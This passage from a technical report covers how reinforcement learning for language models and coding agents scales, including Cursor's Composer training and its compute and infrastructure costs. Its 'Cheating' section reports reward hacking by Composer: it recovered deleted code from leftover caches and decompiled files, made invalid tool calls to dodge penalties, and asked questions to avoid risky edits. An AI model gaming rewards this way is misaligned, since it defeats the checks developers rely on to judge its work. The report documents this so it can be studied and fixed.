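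Khatri and colleagues started from a method close to GRPO and found that rounding made a surprising difference. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61.

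Changing the cap on updates also raised the ceiling substantially. In GRPO, a token whose probability has moved past the cap drops out of the update. A newer objective, CISPO, limits the token's weight instead, so every token still contributes. Removing problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time helped too.

Other changes mostly saved time. The fastest arrangement was a form of asynchronous training in which the generating chips received each new version of the model immediately. It reached nearly the same performance ceiling as alternating between generation and training, but much sooner. How the advantages were scaled made little difference.

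The team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one option at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time, nearly every variant reached the same ceiling, within a margin of error of 0.02. Going back to the older objective lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed *A*. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may only make a strong one learn faster.

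What still raised the ceiling of the complete recipe was scale:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling *A* | *C*mid (GPU-hours) | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer outputs (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer outputs and larger batches take much longer to show a benefit. If both runs start at 0.30, the fitted curve for longer outputs overtakes the standard one only after about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a developer with only 10,000 would get better results from shorter outputs. The larger model showed a benefit sooner, passing the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, although that comparison leaves out the computation used to pretrain it.

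Any rival can copy the 32-bit fix and the newer objective from the paper, so these do little to protect a company's lead. Longer outputs, larger batches and larger models can help protect it, because they benefit only rivals that have the chips for them.

### More attempts or more updates

A developer with a fixed computing budget also has to decide how to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 time to study this question in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They measured the budget as the total number of attempts, which is the number of problems per update multiplied by the attempts per problem and the number of updates.

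With a budget of a million attempts and 32 problems per update, a developer can give the model eight attempts at each problem and make about 3,900 updates, or give it 512 attempts at each problem and make only 61 updates. More attempts at each problem make the comparison between them more reliable, but the model then has fewer chances to change and try again.

The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and going as high as 2,048 gave no further improvement. On problems that the model almost never solved, the best number levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a worse final result than fewer did. Too much of the computation went to problems that the model still failed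 every time.

Extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do on the easier problems, and produced rare successes on the hard ones. They also spread the learning more evenly, because a model that trains on many problems at once can otherwise get better at some at the expense of others.

Khatri and colleagues saw little change when they varied the number between 8 and 32 while keeping the total per update fixed. The two findings are compatible because that range is narrow, and Khatri and colleagues thought clearer differences might appear with much larger batches.

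The number of training problems also limited how many attempts were useful. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256. At 512, the model overfitted, improving on the training problems but getting worse on new ones.

### From mathematics to coding agents

Neither study trained an agent. Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues limit their advice to problems a model answers in a single turn. The general pattern of diminishing returns probably carries over to software agents, but the studies' specific numbers probably don't.

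In a ScaleRL run that mixed maths with standalone programming problems, *B* was 2.05 for maths and 1.09 for programming, so the last gains in programming take much more computation. By the fitted values, maths made 99% of its possible gain within about 27,000 GPU-hours, while programming would need about 113,000.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such curves predict later results and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training mixture and the subject. Skill in maths also did not transfer reliably. After a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same maths problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

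There is less evidence from coding agents. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), the SWE-bench Verified scores of agents with 32 and 72 billion parameters rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same number of points. The agents reached 62.4% and 66.0%, apparently without levelling off. This makes it less surprising that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for its agent Composer 1.5.

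The nearest thing to a scaling law for coding agents asks what to scale. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. They measured loss as −log(success rate) and fitted, for each quantity *D*,

*L* = *K* × *D*^(−α) + *L*∞

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large *D* became, *K* is a constant and α shows how quickly the rest shrinks. For an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, α was 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 24% of the reducible loss, doubling the tasks 15% and doubling the attempts 7%.

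In these experiments, adding attempts increased the amount of training text proportionally, while adding environments or tasks hardly changed it. Extra attempts therefore used the most computation, even though they improved results the least. Most of the benefit of new environments came from unfamiliar codebases, and varying the tools and tests around a familiar codebase helped less.

This is more consistent with the IsoCompute result than it seems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied how to allocate computation across a fixed set of problems and found that extra attempts stop helping, whereas the study by He and colleagues let the set grow. Its models were small, and He and colleagues are more confident in the order of the three exponents than in their values. But if the order holds for larger agents, many developers would gain more from new codebases than from more chips, provided the codebases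 are cheap enough to prepare.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a more basic objection to scaling reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most text well. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit and arrives only at the end of an attempt.

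Even one bit is optimistic. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals one bit when *p* is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 at 1%, because an expected failure provides almost no information. The same is true of a near-certain success.

One bit spread over an attempt of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. Over a million tokens, Ord's guess for tasks that take a person an hour or two, it is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation than pretraining does.

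The arithmetic is correct, but some bits are more useful for training than others. DeepSWE's run of about 102,000 attempts yielded at most 102,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. At one bit per token, 13 of SERA's demonstrations would contain as much information, but SERA's student needed 7,400 of them to reach a similar score. The student received thousands of times more information per GPU-hour than DeepSWE, yet its training still took about a thirteenth as many GPU-hours. Information about whether an agent's own work succeeded is evidently far more useful, bit for bit, than information about how a teacher phrased a sentence.

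Ord anticipates part of this reply, noting that the bits are an upper limit on what a model could learn and that much internet text is of little use for any task. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas developers train on, but less of the unplanned breadth that came from pretraining. That trade-off may be acceptable to a company that sells a coding agent.

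In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses OpenAI's measured results for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation at the time of use takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. This is a serious limit on further scaling, but training still reduces the computation that each later task needs. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an untrained coding agent needed up to ten attempts per task, and an average of 13.6 million tokens, to solve at least 60% of 500 tasks. After ordinary GRPO training, it needed up to five attempts and an average of 6.3 million tokens.

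### From minutes to many hours

The computation needed for an attempt rises quickly as tasks get longer, while the reward remains a single bit. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 software projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a working copy of Slack. They estimate that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours per task, and every agent solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

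In their comparison, the median number of steps is 187 for SWE-bench, 583 for the harder SWE-bench Pro and 2,347 for SWE-Marathon. The average attempt on SWE-Marathon used 27.2 million tokens, counting text again each time the model received it, and the longest used 877 million. Counted the same way, the 100,000-token rollout in the first section uses about 2.5 million tokens. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $5 per million input tokens, an average SWE-Marathon attempt would cost at least $136 before any discount for cached text.

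It is less clear whether agents also become more expensive relative to the people they replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, to estimate what GPT-5 costs per hour of human work. The
 figure was about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the latter being about the same as a human engineer. Ord notes that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates. The method probably also overstates the cost, because it divides a spending limit that must cover the longest tasks by the length of a typical one.

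Either way, with a million tokens per attempt instead of 100,000, the illustrative training run in the first section would take at least 500,000 GPU-hours, more than Meta's entire study used.

Time is a separate limit. ScaleRL lets training run at most eight updates ahead of the attempts it learns from. If each attempt lasts ten hours, the model can make only eight updates in that time, so 1,000 updates take 52 days. Extra chips can run more attempts at once, but they can't shorten this wait much.

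### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can respond by extracting more information from each attempt. He and colleagues compared pass-or-fail rewards with rewards that included at least three checkable signals during the attempt. The denser rewards had the same benefit as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. *SWE-MILE* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents by assigning credit for milestones, and Cursor has used written feedback. These gains are useful but far smaller than the factor of a million in Ord's argument.

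Pass-or-fail rewards can also work better than that argument implies. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used only these rewards to train an agent on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that the agent operates through code. The agent made 259,200 attempts, averaging about 42 turns each, in roughly 2,690 GPU-hours. Reducing the attempts per task from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, but it also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop came from smaller groups of attempts per task and how much from less practice overall.

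Choosing better tasks costs less than generating more attempts. The information formula favours tasks that the agent passes about half the time, and ScaleRL's rule of dropping nearly solved problems is a crude version of this. Checking tasks also costs money, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) puts an audit at $1.30 or more per task. Its training runs each made about 10,000 attempts, and the runs on three matched sets of tasks took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, eight attempts at one task cost between 26 and 63 cents, so an audit costs as much as two to five sets of eight attempts. The audit pays for itself if it removes a broken task that the agent would otherwise attempt many times.

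An attempt also takes less computation if it doesn't have to start from the beginning. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the environment's entire disk after every turn, together with the text the agent had seen by then. For each task, the agent makes two attempts from scratch. If both fail, the same model reads the test results, picks promising points in the failed attempts and writes a new next step for each. Six more attempts continue from saved points, completing a group of eight. Correct set-up before a fatal mistake can therefore be reused, and a task that would have produced only failures may produce a success to learn from.

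On a 27-billion-parameter model, this cut the time per training step by 39.5%. It also gave better results than ordinary GRPO on the same tasks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After GRPO | After SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (Datacurve's benchmark) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the agent worse on two of the three benchmarks. A curve like ScaleRL's might not have predicted this, because it forecasts results on problems of the same kind as the training set. Some of SPROUT's advantage comes from letting the model read the test results, which GRPO reduces to a pass or a fail. Matching just the time saving by adding chips would take a cluster about 65% larger, even if every added chip were as productive as the existing ones.

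## Cursor's Composer: a production coding agent from the inside

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, and since October 2025 it has offered its own agent, Composer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the version it released in March 2026. Customers work with Composer interactively, so it has to be quick and cheap as well as correct. Cursor also has much less hardware than its largest competitors. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, put the number at "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions" in Sequoia Capital's May 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

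### Choosing a base and training it on code

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor compared Kimi with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It ignored their scores on agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning changes an agent's skills so much that earlier scores predict little. Instead, it tested each model's knowledge of programming libraries, its ability to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and how well it predicted the text of Cursor's private codebase.

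Kimi scored highest only on knowledge, with 83.2% to GLM-5's 79.2% and DeepSeek's 68.9%. DeepSeek scored highest on the other two tests. This is odd, because Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger wrote after the launch that Kimi was the strongest on tests of prediction. Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, which may be why Cursor chose it.

The next stage was continued pretraining, mostly on code. Cursor did most of it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. Nvidia's experiments with a similar recipe stopped before reinforcement learning, so they left open whether the benefit lasts. Cursor tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters:

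1. The researchers gave the model a small, a medium or a large amount of continued pretraining, which produced three versions.
2. They fine-tuned each version on the same small dataset and measured its loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss lower by 0.05 means that *p* is about 5% higher on a typical token.
3. They put all three through an identical reinforcement learning run and compared the rewards after a fixed number of steps.

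The lower the loss at step 2, the higher the reward at step 3, so the benefit of continued pretraining lasts, at least on this model. But three data points are weak evidence for a general rule, and a comparison at a fixed number of training steps can't show whether continued pretraining raises the maximum reward or only helps the model reach it sooner. The Meta study found that one can happen without the other. If continued pretraining only speeds up learning, a developer with enough chips could skip it and run reinforcement learning for longer.

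### Practising inside the product

During reinforcement learning, Composer works in a copy of the harness that customers use, with the same tools and a duplicate of the Cursor servers behind them. The tasks follow the mix of requests that customers make. Cursor never trains on the same task twice, and it picks harder tasks more often as the run goes on. It judges difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning earlier attempts took.

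The reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice. Cassano declined to give Sequoia Capital more detail. Cursor also adds smaller rewards and penalties for the agent's behavior, for example when it writes a to-do list and leaves it unfinished. Cursor added some of these during the run. At one point the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

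The usual GRPO formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, which can magnify small penalties. Suppose ten attempts all pass, but one is slightly wordy and scores 0.99 instead of 1. The average is 0.999 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the wordy attempt has an advantage of −3. If that attempt had failed and scored 0, its advantage would also have been −3. Cursor therefore leaves out the division. The two advantages are then −0.009 and −0.9, so the failure counts a hundred times as much as the wordiness.

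A penalty for effort keeps the agent quick:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which shrinks as *x* grows. With illustrative values of *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a unit of effort at *x* = 99 is penalized a tenth as much as the first. The penalty therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to be brief on easy requests but little incentive to give up on hard ones.

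Long tasks exceed the 200,000 tokens that Composer can read at once. When the context fills up, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training makes the model less likely to write summaries that omit something important. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the summaries are about 1,000 tokens long, and the method halves errors from compressing the context, compared with carefully prompted summaries five times as long. Cassano said that Cursor uses this method to let training attempts run to millions of tokens. Ord's objection about one bit per attempt is most serious for attempts this long.

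During Cursor's reinforcement learning run for Composer 2, the model's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already sometimes do, in which case only the average should rise.

### One run in several parts of the world

Cursor split the system into four services: training, environments, inference (running the model to generate rollouts) and evaluation. Each can grow, shrink or fail separately. The training run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, and it kept going through many outages of the environment and inference services.

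Each environment is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and a browser. Cursor runs these on Anyrun, the platform that also hosts its customers' cloud agents. One Anyrun cluster manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and can start more than 500 a second. Demand comes in bursts. Cassano gave the example of a request for 100,000 machines at once, which would take a single cluster over three minutes at 500 a second. Cursor spreads the training work across several clusters so that enough machines are available and the run can continue if one cluster fails. Anyrun can also save the full state of a machine partway through an attempt, so hours of agent work survive if the training job crashes.

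The GPUs are harder to spread across sites. Chips that train together exchange data constantly, so they need to be in one place, with very fast connections between them. But rollouts don't depend on one another and can run anywhere, as long as each site has a recent copy of the model. Cursor trained in a single cluster and generated rollouts in others across the United States and Europe, through the hosting company Fireworks AI. When few customers were online, Cursor also borrowed chips that normally served Composer 1.5.

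Cursor keeps the copies recent by sending only the differences between one training step's model and the next, since more than 98% of the stored values stay the same. The receiving site uses the differences to rebuild exactly the same model. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives the size of a full model as 1,024 GiB, which would take about 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link, while a training step takes five to fifteen minutes. The differences in Fireworks AI's example average 20.3 GiB, which would take about 17 seconds.

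Rounding is the reason so few values change. In an example from AI Engineer (2026), a value near 1 in the common 16-bit format has to move by about 0.0039 before it rounds to a different number, but a typical update in reinforcement learning moves it by 0.000003. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy of the values, where these small updates add up and occasionally become large enough to change a rounded value.

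Fireworks AI sells this service, so it has an interest in making it look good. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) describes a separate test of the same idea, on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions. Sending only the changes cut the data sent for an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 79, and the system came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre.

This affects whether computing power can protect a company's lead. Few sellers can provide one enormous cluster, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI told Sequoia Capital that a cluster twice the size of Composer's would have been much harder to find. A company has far more sellers to choose from if it can use leftover capacity on two continents. A giant cluster is then an advantage mostly in pretraining and in the update step.

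How much that leaves depends on how many chips generate rollouts. Cassano called it a myth that generating takes more computation than training, and said that in principle one chip for rollouts is enough for every three that train. This matches the 2*N* against 6*N* from the first section. Chen and colleagues used the opposite ratio, three for rollouts to one for training, and their training chips still waited. Cassano blames poorly optimised open-source software for such results. Software surely explains some of the gap, but the one-to-three ratio also assumes enough simultaneous rollouts to keep every chip busy, which long contexts make difficult. Cursor has not published its actual split, so one-to-three is best read as a target.

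### Four-bit arithmetic

Storing parameters in fewer bits makes generation faster because the chip has fewer bytes to fetch. Most models store each parameter in 16 bits. Composer 2 uses a 4-bit format called NVFP4 in its expert layers, which hold most of the parameters. Each block of 16 values also shares an 8-bit scale, bringing the average to 4.5 bits per value. For these layers, the chip fetches about 3.6 times fewer bytes than it would at 16 bits.

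Coarser rounding could worsen the mismatch between generation and training that Khatri and colleagues fixed with more precise numbers. Cursor instead made the training cluster round as coarsely as the inference clusters when it re-reads a rollout. The backward pass has no counterpart in inference to match, so Cursor uses 8-bit numbers there.

Small numerical details could make training fail. The original 4-bit format has an additional scale that covers a whole batch of numbers, so the rounding of one token depends on later tokens. This leaks information from later tokens to earlier ones, and training diverged. Giving each token its own scale solved the problem. In another case, a faster but less exact division method ruined runs after about a hundred steps.

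Kimi's design makes the mismatch worse. For each token, a layer picks 8 of its 384 "experts", blocks of parameters that specialise in different inputs. A difference in the fifth decimal place can make the layer pick a different expert, and the update then changes an expert that wasn't used in the rollout. Cursor has the inference software record which experts it used and makes the training software use the same ones, except where the choice looks implausible.

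None of this needs more chips. It needs people who can write very low-level code, and Cursor has published some of theirs.

### Which change made Composer better

Cursor measures progress on CursorBench, a private benchmark that it builds from its engineers' own sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution. The typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version, and the task descriptions are short and vague. One consists of an error message and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Other AI agents grade the solutions.

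The Composer 2 report tests three versions of Composer and the unmodified Kimi K2.5 on the same edition of the benchmark, CursorBench-3, and on two public ones. All of these scores come from Cursor's harness:

| | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 38.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 | 36.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 47.3 |

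The step from Composer 1 to 1.5 looks like a clean test of the effect of computation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which took more computation than pretraining that model. Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher on CursorBench. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, so this is an average gain of about 1.4 points per doubling.

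Even that is probably too generous, because Cursor changed other things at the same time. Composer 1.5 reasons in writing before it acts, which Cursor calls critical to the model's intelligence. This version also learned to summarise its own work. Both changes need reinforcement learning to be useful, so nobody outside Cursor can say how much of the 6.2 points came from them and how much from the extra computation. Cursor has not published a fair test, which would train the same design with a twentieth of the computation.

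Composer 2 then gained 17.1 points. It had a new base model, continued pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which Sanger described as "a 4x scale-up". If that means four times as much as Composer 1.5 had, and each doubling still added 1.4 points, the extra reinforcement learning would account for about 3 points. The other 14 would come from the new base model, continued pretraining and better methods. This estimate is rough because gains per doubling normally shrink and a better base model may learn more from each attempt.

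The contrast is smaller on the public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug reports in several programming languages, Composer 1.5 gained more than Composer 2, 9.0 points against 7.8. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, Composer 2 gained more, 13.8 points against 7.9. Composer 2 was the bigger overhaul, and its advantage was largest on Cursor's own benchmark.

Composer 2's improvement depended on Cursor's own training as well as on Kimi, the base model from Moonshot. Kimi by itself scored 36.0 on CursorBench, below even Composer 1, and Cursor's training added 25 points. According to VentureBeat, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 and Cursor's training for the rest. Computation therefore mattered a great deal, but the versions suggest that, by early 2026, Cursor gained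 more by using it on a stronger base and more code than by giving the old base still more practice.

Some of the 25 points also reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools, which Kimi had never trained with. Moonshot reports that Kimi scores 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, nearly matching Composer 2 and eight points above the score Cursor measured for Kimi. Other companies' models are also unfamiliar with Cursor's tools, which puts them at a disadvantage on CursorBench.

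Any rival can download the same base model. Cursor may not depend on it for long, however. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, has told Congress it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

### Running out of hard tasks

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, again building on Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total computation at 85%. If that is comparable with the earlier 75%, Cursor's own training computation nearly doubled, from 3 to 5.7 times that of the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, a much larger increase.

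The reason was that Composer had begun to get most of its training problems right. If the model passes a task with probability *p*, all *n* attempts in a group pass with probability *pⁿ*, and then correctness gives it nothing to learn from. For groups of 16 (Cursor has not published its own number):

| Pass rate on a task | Groups in which all 16 attempts pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost none |
| 90% | 19% |
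| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

When a model improves from 90% to 99% on a task, most of the computation used on that task is therefore wasted. Adding chips or repeating old tasks doesn't help. Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones throughout the run.

One way to make these tasks is feature deletion. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature while keeping everything else running. Composer must then write the feature again, and the tests for that feature determine the reward. The code is real, the original shows that a solution exists, and nobody has to write the tests. A developer can also delete many features from one codebase. But He and colleagues found that unfamiliar codebases help a model more than new tasks in familiar ones, so 25 times as many tasks probably helps less than 25 times as much variety would.

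### Cheating

Deleting a feature can leave traces of it elsewhere in the environment. In one task, Composer found a cache left behind by a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of the function it was supposed to write. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a programming interface. This is a problem in training because the reward strengthens the habit of searching for leftovers instead of the ability to design the missing code.

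This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the work the developers wanted to reward. Cursor attributes it to creating tasks on a large scale. Nobody can inspect every task by hand, and a more capable model finds flaws that a weaker one would miss. Cursor used a second set of AI agents to monitor the attempts and diagnose the problem. These agents add to the computation needed at this scale, though Cursor doesn't say by how much.

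Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that cheating is also hard to notice in simulated tasks, because a model that cheats gets a higher score. They describe a second kind of training that uses the reactions of real customers. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model, in a cycle that takes about five hours. In a test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

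Composer also learned to exploit loopholes here. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it seemed likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward.

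Customers' sessions are an attractive source of training data because Cursor's service already produces the rollouts. But each request produces only one attempt, so there are no other attempts at the same task to compare it with. The training signal is noisy and requires very large batches, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that GPUs sit idle for long periods between updates. The model also has to be good already, or nobody will use it. For now, this method can refine an agent already trained on simulated tasks. A rival with more chips but fewer users would still find it the hardest part of Cursor's approach to copy, which supports Patel and AJ's view that usage data protects a lead better than hardware does.

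### Correcting one turn in a long attempt

An attempt can contain hundreds of tool calls, and one mistake barely affects the final reward. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist but still passes the tests, the update reinforces the bad call too.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction aimed at the turn where the mistake happened:

1. The system inserts a short hint into the context just before the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
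2. The model reads the context with the hint and calculates new probabilities for its next tokens. The missing tool becomes less likely and the valid ones more likely.
3. The update moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

If the model gives the missing tool a probability of 40% without the hint and 2% with it, the update pushes the 40% down towards 2%. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the ordinary reward.

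This is distillation with the model as its own teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the hint. Like SERA's student, the model gets a correction for every token in the turn, and it needs no stronger model to copy. The extra computation is small compared with the attempt itself, because the model only has to reread the context and score an existing turn.

The method works only where someone or something can find the mistake and describe the remedy. That is easy when the model calls a missing tool, because the error message shows where the mistake is. Cursor also used the method for coding style and for how the model communicates. A bad design decision that causes a failure two hundred turns later is much harder to trace. Cursor has published no comparison with and without the hints, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the improvement in Composer 2.5.

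### Composer 2.5 against its rivals

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the CursorBench of May 2026, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Outside evidence is useful because Cursor writes the tasks, supplies the harness and runs the tests, and Epoch AI's listing takes its results from Cursor's leaderboard. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's index of three other coding benchmarks, with each model in its own company's harness, Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, and Opus cost $4.14. Composer was a little further behind on this index than on CursorBench, but it was still close to the best models, for about a tenth of the price of Opus.

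Scores from different versions of CursorBench can't be compared directly. After version 3.0, Cursor added tasks on planning and code review and changed some of the grading. It then added tests of instruction following, and in version 4.0 it added much longer projects. Composer 2.5's score of 27.7% on Cursor's version 4.0 leaderboard in November 2026 reflects these harder tasks, not a decline in the model.

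Comparisons within version 4.0 are fair, and Composer does poorly in them. The top entry, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, scores 57.8%, though it costs $13.43 per task against Composer's $0.68. The comparison with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic sells as a cheap option, is more telling. At medium effort, Haiku scores 36.9% for $0.17 per task. Six months after its release, Composer 2.5 had lost its price advantage to a model that also solved more of the tasks.

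## What running the tests costs

Training a coding agent requires machines that can run its code, so Cursor needs hundreds of thousands of virtual machines as well as its GPUs. During each attempt at a task, called a rollout, the agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. One training update in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 64 rollouts for each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 in total.

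A slow CPU can also hold up an expensive GPU, since the agent can't choose its next command until the previous one finishes. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) points out that a GPU running one attempt at a time would sit idle during every tool call. If the model writes for two seconds and each command then takes six, one attempt keeps the GPU busy a quarter of the time, so at least four attempts must overlap to keep it busy all the time. GPU memory limits how many long attempts can overlap.

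### The rollout infrastructure tax

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures the delay that comes from the environment alone, leaving out the model's own time and the calculation of rewards. It compares four ways of running an environment:

- a single container, which packages a codebase with its dependencies but shares the operating system of the machine it runs on
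- a hosted sandbox, a ready-made environment rented from a specialist company
- containers managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes them across a cluster
- a cloud virtual machine, which is more strongly isolated than a container.

The researchers ran the same fixed commands in all four environments and repeated each measurement 100 times. The lightest workload was a minimal command, the next inspected a Python project that was already loaded, and the heaviest downloaded the project, applied a patch and ran its tests.

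Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the cloud virtual machine slowest. On the heaviest workload, the gap between those two shrank to a factor of about 1.9, because downloading the project and running its tests take time in any environment.

The researchers also timed attempts of 10, 50 and 150 actions. At 150 actions, an attempt took 23.4 seconds with the fastest option and 42.5 seconds with the slowest. A million attempts of that length would take 6,495 worker-hours with the fastest option and 11,811 with the slowest, or 1.8 times as many.

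All five authors work for Daytona, which sells environments of this kind, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters. They don't name the supplier of the hosted sandbox. They also turned off the caching and other tuning that a large developer would normally use, which probably makes the differences larger than in a well-run system.

Even taken at face value, the extra 5,316 worker-hours add little direct cost. At four GPU-minutes per rollout, a million rollouts use about 67,000 GPU-hours. The extra worker-hours would add 8% to the bill if a CPU worker cost as much as a GPU, and it costs much less. The delay matters more if it leaves GPUs idle, which depends on how well the system overlaps its attempts.

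CPUs are also idle much of the time. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ARL-Tangram*, found that coding environments at the Chinese company Xiaomi were in use for only 47% of their lifetime. The rest of the time, the CPU capacity reserved for them sat idle while the model was writing. The researchers' system assigns CPU cores to an attempt for one command at a time and keeps the attempt's files and memory in place between commands. It also spreads the final tests over as many as 32 cores when enough are free.

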